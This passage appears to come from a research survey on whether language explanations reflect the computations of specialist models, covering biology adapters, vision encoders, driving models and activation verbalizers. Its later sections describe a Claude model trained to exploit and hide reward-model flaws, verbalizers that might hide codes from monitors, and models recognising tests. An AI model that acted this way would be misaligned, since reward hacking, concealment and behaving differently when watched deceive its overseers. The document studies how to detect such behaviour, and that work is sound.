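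But 135 of the 145 held-out questions used genomes that had also appeared in training with different text. Fang and colleagues combined the held-out questions with a validation set and split them by whether the genome had appeared in training. Accuracy was 69.1% on seen genomes and 14.8% on the 72 questions with new genomes. Always answering "T to C" would have scored 11.1% on those 72, about three fewer correct answers. The model had mostly memorised the mutations of particular genomes.

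The disease predictions still did not depend much on the DNA. They were right 97.0% of the time, and shuffling reduced that by only 2.1 percentage points because the gene's name was still in the prompt. The model could now state a fact from its vectors without using that fact in its answer.

An adapter for a weather model could pass a held-out test in the same misleading way. Forecasts made six hours apart during one hurricane are nearly identical, so a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. Developers would need to hold out whole storms, and preferably whole seasons, to find out whether the adapter works on storms that were not in its training data.

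### Vectors that the language model takes for names

BioReason had text to fall back on. Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026), in *AI Mindmeld*, tested adapters in prompts where the vector was often the only information about a protein or molecule. They kept every language model frozen, so only the adapters could learn. Their design also adds the vector at six layers of the language model, where TS-Reasoner and BioVERSE add it only at the input. At each of those layers, the adapter combines the placeholder's current activation h with a vector δ computed from the specialist's representation:

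u = (1 − α) h/‖h‖ + α δ/‖δ‖

The program replaces h with u, rescaled to h's original length. The weight α, learned separately for each layer, controls how much of the specialist's information enters that layer.

The largest language model tested, Kimi K2.6, answered familiar kinds of yes-or-no questions about new proteins with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. A larger adapter matched probes trained directly on the specialist's vectors. On kinds of question left out of training, it reached 0.88 for proteins, compared with 0.96 for probes trained on labelled examples of those questions. Results for molecules varied more. Adapters predicted quite well whether a molecule was heavy, but did about as well as guessing on whether it was a metabolite.

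The language models often treated the vector as a protein's name. In its reasoning, one model wrote as if the user had typed "Parvalbumin beta", the correct name. In another case, the vector represented a spider toxin, but the model wrote that the user had asked about "Biotin-16-XX". Golkar and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the language models' own training included no such vectors. Their method probably also encourages this behavior, because it first fits each adapter to the activations a language model produces when reading the names of proteins and molecules.

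All three language models had a lower average AUROC on protein questions when asked to reason before answering. Golkar and colleagues limited the reasoning to 200 tokens and included cases that hit the limit, which may account for part of the loss. But when they gave Kimi the protein's true name as text instead of the vector, reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.03. They suggest that the model turns the vector into a name and then reasons mostly from the name, without using the vector's other information.

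The vector contains more than the protein's name. Golkar and colleagues asked each language model to infer a protein's name from its vector, then replaced the vector with that name. Performance fell in all three models. Wrongly inferred names could explain that fall, so they also compared proteins that share the same name. The vectors still helped the models tell which of these proteins were longer than 320 amino acids and what kinds of organism they came from.

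A direct answer may reflect the specialist's representation better than an answer the language model gives after reasoning. If a weather adapter's language model misidentified an unusual storm as Hurricane Ida, its reasoning could be sensible but based on its training data about Ida rather than on the weather model's representation of the storm. An overseer might learn more by asking narrow questions, such as whether the ridge is weakening, and could compare the answers with a probe's.

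### Finding words for projected image vectors

Some of the evidence from vision is more encouraging. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined 15 vision-language models to see whether image vectors resemble anything in language once inside the language model. In nine of these, they had trained only the adapter and kept the image encoder and language model frozen.

Their method starts by running nearly three million image captions through each language model and storing the activation for every word in context, at several layers. For each patch of an image, it then finds the five stored activations most similar to the patch's own. A patch showing part of a building might match "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with people's on a sample of 1,020 cases.

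On average, 68% of image patches had a fitting word. Two older methods, which compare image vectors with the language model's fixed input or output vocabulary, found one for only 32% and 24%. The image vectors entering the language model were more similar to its middle-layer representations of words than to its input representations of words. This fits with Golkar and colleagues' finding that their adapters worked better when they added vectors at deeper layers.

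The standard for a fitting word was fairly generous, since a patch counted if at least one of five words described it, was conceptually related to it or described something elsewhere in the image. A match also doesn't establish that the language model uses the patch in its answer, just as a successful probe didn't establish that kind of use in BioReason. The matches do suggest that some adapters map images close to suitable concepts the language model already has, which makes it less surprising that training a small adapter can be enough.

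One of the encoders, DINOv2, learned from images alone and is the closest of these to a weather model. Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for most of its patches too, but the captions that language models wrote from its vectors scored 4.4 out of 10 for accuracy and detail, compared with 6.8 for encoders that learned from images and text together. Pictures mostly show things that people have words for, but a weather model may also represent things that people have no words for.

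## Driving models that state reasons for their actions

Vision-language-action driving models take in camera images and the car's recent motion, write a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then output a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The reason comes before the trajectory and can affect it, whereas a language adapter's words about a weather model have no effect on the forecast. Researchers can test this by changing the reason, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring in metres how far the trajectory moves. Words attached to other non-linguistic outputs have not been tested as directly.

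### How the text can reach the trajectory

A driving model's written reasoning can affect its trajectory only if the model's design connects the two. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied four models that connect them in three different ways.

AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its trajectory as one sequence. It predicts special tokens that stand for short movements after the words, in the same way that it predicts the words themselves.

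In Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a language model writes one sentence about what the car should do and why. A separate action module, a diffusion model, then turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps, using the language model's stored activations for both the images and the sentence.

ORION answers three rounds of questions, about the general scene, the important objects and what the car should do. Its planner receives a planning embedding, a list of numbers from the language model, instead of the text of these answers. The answers can influence the embedding, but it can also carry information from the cameras that the answers don't mention.

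In some models, the stated reasoning has no effect on the planned trajectory. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their study because its planning module doesn't take the reasoning as input, so editing the text couldn't change the trajectory.

A model that receives its reasoning as an input when choosing a trajectory can still learn to ignore it, much as BioReason made little use of its DNA vectors when the text could predict the disease. All four models choose a trajectory a from p(a | c, x), where c is the reasoning and x is all other input, including the images, the motion history and any driving instructions. If a model has learned to drive from x alone, then p(a | c, x) = p(a | x), and changing the reasoning has no effect on the choice of trajectory.

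### Training with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) removed reasoning from a model's training data to test whether it helps the model plan. They collected about 50,000 moments of real driving. For each one, they gave GPT-4.1 the images, a structured description of the scene and the path the human driver then took, and GPT-4.1 wrote a reason for that path. They then fine-tuned several versions of a vision-language model, each with different parts of the data missing.

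Removing the car's motion and navigation data sharply lowered the planning scores, while removing the reasoning made little difference. A version trained without images or reasoning matched or beat the full version. A car's speed and recent positions largely predict where it will be a few seconds later, so a model can score well on much ordinary driving without using images.

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not restore the link between the reasoning and the plan. The training rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct output format, but did not check whether the trajectory followed from the reason. They propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning is a by-product of training and the plan comes mostly from the motion and navigation data.

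They offer a quick test for this shortcut that needs no retraining. A tester slightly alters the car's speed or past positions and measures how much the planning score falls. A large fall suggests that the model relies too heavily on those numbers, but the result can be ambiguous because a good planner should also respond to a change in speed.

Manalu and colleagues point out that the training experiments, which compare separately trained models, show whether practice at writing reasons improves driving, but not whether a given model's trajectory depends on the reason it has just written. The reasons in this dataset were also written after the fact by GPT-4.1, which saw the path a human driver had taken and guessed why. A model could learn to write such guesses and to copy the driver's path as two separate skills.

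### Reversing the stated decision

Manalu and colleagues tested finished models by editing the reasoning and keeping everything else the same. They used five edits:

- **Rewritten decision:** a language model changes the decision, so that "nudge left" around a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" around a truck on the left.
- **Negated decision:** a template contradicts the original, for example by replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear.
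- **Swapped decision:** the decision sentence comes from another scene.
- **Filler:** dots replace the text, at the same length.
- **Deletion:** the model gets no reasoning at all.

Any change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. To correct for this, they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the paraphrase's effect. For an edit T in scene s, they calculated

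d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s))

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

where a_self is the trajectory that follows the model's own reasoning, a_T is the trajectory after the edit, and D is the average distance between matching points on the two. If a reversed decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 m.

For comparison, they blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives average effects in metres, from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events in Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The paraphrase effect has been subtracted in every column except the last.

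| Model (dataset) | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Filler | Deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.393 | 0.450 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.194 | 0.178 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.219 | 3.24 |
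| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded consistently to the meaning of the text. The three decision edits moved its trajectory 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text had almost the same effect as paraphrasing it. Perhaps the sentence the model writes usually adds little to what the action module already gets from the images, but a sentence that contradicts the images can still change the plan. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-R1's trajectory 15% as far as blanking the cameras did, but the other two decision edits hardly moved it.

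AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on its content. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had, on average, about 16% of the camera effect in these two models, compared with about 3% for the decision edits. Some of the difference may come from unfamiliar input, since a model trained to write reasons may never have had to plan from a row of dots. Another possible explanation for ORION's result is that the decision edits changed the justification that follows its recommended action, so the recommendation itself may still have guided the planner.

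Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and action is weak. However, blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison because it deprives the model of nearly everything it needs. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its trajectory by 2.1 m on average, about the width of a car, which could matter a great deal on a real road. But these distances don't include direction, so they don't show that the car moved in the way the new text described.

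### Whether the car does what the text says

A simpler check compares a model's unedited reason with its own trajectory. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model had written that it would move left or right and checked which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

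The measurement may understate how well the Alpamayo models' text matches their trajectories. Some of their sentences describe small nudges around parked vehicles, and on a curved road the bend could determine which side the trajectory ends on. Even so, this measurement and the editing results rank AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 in opposite orders. AutoVLA's trajectories agreed with its text but barely changed under most edits that altered the text's meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories responded to meaning, but the direction it stated did not predict where the car went.

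ORION shows how misleading agreement between a model's text and its driving can be. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA and checked whether the text and the trajectory agreed about speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. ORION had the highest agreement overall, between 74% and 100% depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard.

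They then replaced ORION's text on an empty road. Of the texts they wrote by hand, the only one that made the car brake more than usual was an instruction to accelerate. They also took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive. It shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 m over three seconds. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on that route, shortened the path by 0.85 m. So ORION's text does affect its driving, but through patterns unrelated to what the words mean to a reader.

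Alpamayo-1.5 again responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead, and the simulated car travelled 20.1 m less than usual over 5.9 seconds. On a suburban route, the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four attempts. With text telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. Stated reasons that control the car are useful for oversight, but they also mean that a hallucinated reason can stop the car.

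Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper limits, because Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real video and the models probably process simulated images less well. They found effects a fifth to a third as strong in Alpamayo-R1 and attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received. But they also say that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger base model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

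### A scene where contradictory reasons changed nothing

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with this. They replaced the reasoning of four models with rationales that called for incompatible actions, and hid different combinations of the other inputs. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory stayed the same in every combination. Another model, OpenREAD, kept its trajectory whenever it had the camera images.

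This test covered a single scene, and Chembu and colleagues present it only as proof that such cases exist. A model's text can have no effect on its actions in one scene and still affect them on average across hundreds, especially if the images in that one scene leave little doubt about what to do. Nguyen and colleagues likewise report that the text's influence on Alpamayo-1.5 depends on how visually prominent an obstacle is.

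CausalDriveBench consists mostly of 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car, such as whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as evidence that language and planning are separate. But a comparison between models can't show whether any one model's trajectory follows its reasoning. Thirteen models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

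Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on the questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language backbone. Chembu and colleagues found the largest losses when training had rewarded reasoning that fit familiar trajectories, and the smallest when it had rewarded correct answers separately from driving. They compared only four such pairs, but the pattern suggests that developers who tie a model's words more closely to its movements can make it worse at judging what matters in a scene.

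### Removing the object that the reason names

If a model writes that it is slowing for a truck, deleting the truck from the images should change both the reason and the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. Software located the object named in each reason and outlined it in every frame and camera view, and people corrected the outlines. ObjectClear, an image-editing model, then filled in the background. The researchers chose it because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare, which could reveal that the object had been there. Five people rated its edits 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for two alternatives.

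The test used 104 to 164 objects per model. In every case the new reasoning stopped treating the object as present, so the text responds to the images. The trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

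Manalu and colleagues inspected all the results by eye but don't report how often this happened. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the text influences the car's trajectory. Removing the truck changes the images that both depend on, so the two could change together without any such influence.

### Rewarding reasons that fit the action

Since ordinary training doesn't make the reasoning match the driving, developers can try rewarding a match directly. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did this with a critic called Pinocchio. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then outputs a trajectory. Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, checks five links:

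- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification fits the description
- whether the decision fits the justification
- whether the trajectory fits the decision
- whether the trajectory fits the justification

For each link between two parts u and v, Pinocchio outputs c(u, v), its estimate of the probability that they are consistent. Reinforcement learning then maximises

−ADE + Σ λ log c(u, v)

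where ADE is the average distance between the model's trajectory and the human driver's, and λ sets how much each link counts. The logarithm punishes clear contradictions heavily. A link that Pinocchio rates at 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one that it rates at 0.01 costs about 4.6.

Pinocchio was trained on American roads and tested on roughly 20,000 scenes from Germany, where all five links were consistent in 61.4% of its outputs. This compares with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning that matched a reference. Pinocchio's average trajectory error was 4.32 m, slightly worse than the trajectory-only model's 4.17 m. Consistency was judged by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. In a check on 100 examples, however, Gemini agreed with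 the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

Pinocchio makes the text agree with the action but doesn't ensure that the text causes it, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. In their terms, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model can earn the reward by changing its trajectory to fit its words, or by changing its words to fit a trajectory it would have chosen anyway. Writing the words first doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the model has already processed the images and can compute the likely path while it writes.

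They also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded appropriately in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.5% (about three) for the trajectory-only model. This difference is too small to show much.

### Copying the reasons of a rule-based planner

A program whose decisions people can trace is a more promising source of reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used three conventional planners that choose a path by explicit rules. One keeps a safe gap to the car ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third generates several candidate paths, rejects the unsafe ones and picks the best of the rest.

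Gao and colleagues ran the planners in simulation and recorded which safety rules were active, which candidates failed and why the planner chose the one it did. A program turned each record into a short text describing the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision. They then trained a vision-language model to write this text and output the planner's trajectory. They used 70% of their 520 driving scenarios for training and the rest for validation and testing.

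The reasons improved the driving. With three cameras, the average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 m without reasoning to 0.28 m with concise reasoning and 0.26 m with detailed reasoning. The share of trajectories that missed the target by more than a set distance fell from 8.3% to 6.9% and 6.4%, respectively. With eight cameras, detailed reasoning lowered the error from 0.54 m to 0.26 m.

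These reasons are better training material than captions or GPT-4.1's guesses, because they describe the computation that chose the path. In terms of Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the labels record what the system did rather than what a person would have believed about it, as a caption does. Gao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the trained model's reasoning is tied to its action by construction. But the reasons describe the planner's computation, and the trained model is a different network that learned to imitate the planner's text and path. It could learn to produce each from the images without using one to get the other.

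The lower error is some evidence that the model uses the text, particularly since Song and colleagues found almost no benefit from post-hoc reasons, but it isn't proof. Learning to write about gaps and safety rules might improve the model's internal representation of the road, which would help the trajectory even if the model ignored the finished sentence. Gao and colleagues measured only how close the trajectories were to the planners'. The edits that Manalu and colleagues used would show whether the model uses the text. If the text says that the car ahead is 30 m away and a tester changes this to 8 m, a model that uses the text should brake.

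A planner can also drive badly even when the reasons given for its actions are true. A model trained only on the lane-changing planner missed its target in about 30% of cases, because that planner handles turns and junctions poorly. Gao and colleagues therefore used whichever planner performed best in each type of scenario.

### Correcting the reason before the car acts

If a model's text does control its actions, an overseer can intervene by correcting the text. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a system called TRUST to do this while a model is still writing. TRUST is a separate vision-language model that reads the images and the reasoning so far and estimates the probability that the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST steers the choice of the next word among the driving model's ten most likely candidates:

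π_TRUST(w) ∝ π(w) exp[β(g(w) − ḡ)]

Here π(w) is the probability the driving model gave to word w, and g(w) is TRUST's estimate of the log-odds that the reasoning will end up correct if w comes next. ḡ is the average of g over the ten candidates, and β sets the strength of the correction, which does not change the driving model's weights.

TRUST raised Alpamayo-1.5's share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5. It corrected 76% of the wrong reasons and made about 6% of the right ones wrong. On a smaller sample judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose similarly, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

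Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 simulated drives. On the 300 hardest, collisions fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). Over all 888, they fell from 144 to 136, which was not statistically significant, and collisions on the easier drives rose from 98 to 104. The way the researchers chose the hard drives may explain part of this pattern. They selected drives where the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path, and some of those probably went badly by chance and would have gone better on any second attempt. But a simpler method that picked the best of four complete reasons had the same advantage and did not reduce collisions on the hard drives, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

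TRUST relies on a causal link that already exists between Alpamayo-1.5's text and its actions. Without such a link, it can make a model's text more accurate without improving its actions. In the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA, which lacks the link, TRUST raised the accuracy of statements about whether the model was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its stated next action from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the model's success rate over 1,509 attempts at household tasks barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

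The arm's movements rarely matched the text. Before the corrections, the gripper moved as stated after 9.0% of the intentions to grasp or release, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and didn't noticeably move after the rest. Some of those intentions may have been stated too early, while the arm was still approaching the object, but that wouldn't explain why the gripper moved the opposite way more often than the stated way.

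Karnik and colleagues then replaced the arm's reasoning in 100 attempts:

| Reasoning given to the arm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Stated action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The replacements changed 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, so the text affected the arm, but correct reasoning helped no more than gibberish. DeepThinkVLA's developers had used reinforcement learning partly to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions.

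## Putting internal activations into words

A driving model that explains its own actions can leave out what led to them. An activation verbalizer describes another model's activations, so it might reveal things that the other model computes but never states. Researchers developed the two main verbalizer designs on language models and have since adapted one to an image generator.

### Answering questions about an activation

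An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and answers questions in words about the target's internal state. Most language adapters instead answer questions about the data a specialist model has processed.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, describe the usual procedure. The oracle's prompt contains a few placeholders followed by a question, such as "What is this model's conversational style?" At a chosen layer, a program adds a target activation h to the oracle's own activation v at each placeholder:

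v′ = v + (‖v‖/‖h‖) h

The fraction rescales h to the same length as v, so neither overwhelms the other. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle might answer "A pirate-like style."

Training an oracle takes many activations paired with questions and correct answers. Researchers usually get the answers by controlling what the target reads. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers take activations from that conversation and ask the oracle how the chatbot engages the user, which they already know from the instruction.

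The question can mislead the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

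### Whose knowledge the answer contains

An oracle is a language model with plenty of knowledge of its own, so a correct answer may reveal little about the target. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this with simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They compared two verbalization methods, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT trains a language model to answer questions from the activations at every position in a text, much like an activation oracle. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model that has had no extra training.

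LIT averaged 64% over six kinds of question and Patchscopes averaged 38%, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer. Llama also scored 64% when it read the original text and the question, without any activations. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method scored at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question. LIT may therefore also recover the name of the country from the activations and supply the currency from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

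Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by making up people with fictional countries, foods and games. They trained the target model on biographies of these people and confirmed that it had learned the facts. Verbalizers that had not been trained on the biographies scored zero on every attribute.

They then used a larger set of people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the verbalizer on the facts as well. LIT's average accuracy was 24% when both models had learned the facts and 27% when only the verbalizer had. Guessing among so few answers probably accounts for part of both scores, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

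These experiments used fairly small models and short factual questions, but a weather oracle could fail in the same way. If it extracted only the presence of a hurricane in the Atlantic from the activations, its language model could still add the weakening ridge to the explanation, based on text about hurricanes in its training data.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need questions or labelled answers. A verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. A second network, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise

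L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is a description sampled from V, h has been scaled to length 1, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to h.

They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

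The training objective does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The text is readable because of how training starts. Both networks begin as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. A plain copy writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the copies first on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it has learned.

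The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating one language model's guesses about another, and the reconstruction reward has to teach it to describe what the activation contains. Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest had proposed similar rewards, and the counterexample to their proposals was a reporter that hides a code in its phrasing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a code. However, some early runs without the summaries ended up producing garbled text even as their FVE rose.

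### Audit findings that other methods confirmed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to investigate odd behaviour in Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

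In another case, researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem and a code-running tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence an output, supported this and showed that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

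The researchers also tested a description by editing it. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the descriptions suggested that Claude planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

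A similar edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Claude then gave more odd numbers, which the user had asked for. This result is more convincing because the edit, unlike the mouse edit, didn't name the answer. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the result shows only that the state affects the choice. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

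The most demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scores its answers, and to hide that it did this. AI agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions found the root cause without access to the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably find it.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so it already contained knowledge of those flaws. That knowledge probably helped here, because the verbalizer and the target had learned the same things. In Li and colleagues' tests, the verbalizer's own knowledge made its answers misleading.

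### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not lower the reconstruction score.

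Similarly, the explanation "A strong hurricane in the western Atlantic, which the model is turning north because the ridge weakens" might reconstruct a weather activation well because of its first seven words. The reward would then not check whether the weakening ridge is the reason the model turns the storm north.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one released autoencoder for this weakness. He used its reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor and measured how close each description came to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The right description came closer in all 320 comparisons. He then had another language model change a single claim in a description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original came closer than the altered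 version only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also had to assume that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true, but some were probably false, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor one false claim over another. Rewording a description without changing its meaning moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description did, so a private code is unlikely to explain the result. He suggests adding a term to the training objective that rewards descriptions for separating true accounts from false ones.

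Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak link between truth and reconstruction. On average, removing a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did. Šekrst and Geld reply that this could be because true claims are more closely related to the text, since removing related false claims also harmed reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones. All these claims were about the text Claude had read, so the test can't show whether claims about Claude's reasoning are true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat as training continued, although one might expect an objective that favoured truth to reduce it.

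Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details. A description of a text on Korean history might correctly name the dynasty but cite a source that the text never mentions. They also trust claims that recur in the descriptions generated at neighbouring words, as these were more often true in their tests.

### What the descriptions add and what they leave out

Some descriptions contain information that the target model can't easily give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), the small language model Qwen3-8B judged the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was more accurate when it read a few descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

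The verbalizer was a retrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so the improvement didn't come from a larger model reading the text. The improvement suggests that Qwen detects clues about a writer that it uses poorly when answering questions. The advantage may be specific to weak models, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

The descriptions can also miss things the target represents, depending on the concept and the layer. Bazzani and Mossing used versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the verbalizer revealed the secret more reliably when it read an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. In the test on the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions from an autoencoder near the middle of the network mentioned flaws in the scoring model, but those from one two-thirds of the way through did not.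 The later descriptions still mentioned individual habits that resulted from those flaws, so an overseer could have read accurate descriptions and missed the cause. If a description doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it.

More training doesn't necessarily help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used on maths problems, even as reconstruction improved. The reward favours whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an overseer needs. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy briefly at the end of training, but when they rewarded it throughout, the descriptions became vague.

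They also tested whether a description of Qwen's activations could reveal what caused its answer. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A second model had to judge this from the description. Its accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, and better autoencoder designs didn't raise it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even a perfect description of an activation could fail to explain why the model gave its answer.

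Calibration is also a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to estimate how often Claude recognised that it was being tested, which matters because a model might behave better when it knows this. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. On ten of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. The share flagged rose when they made Claude's internal state more test-aware and fell when they made it less so.

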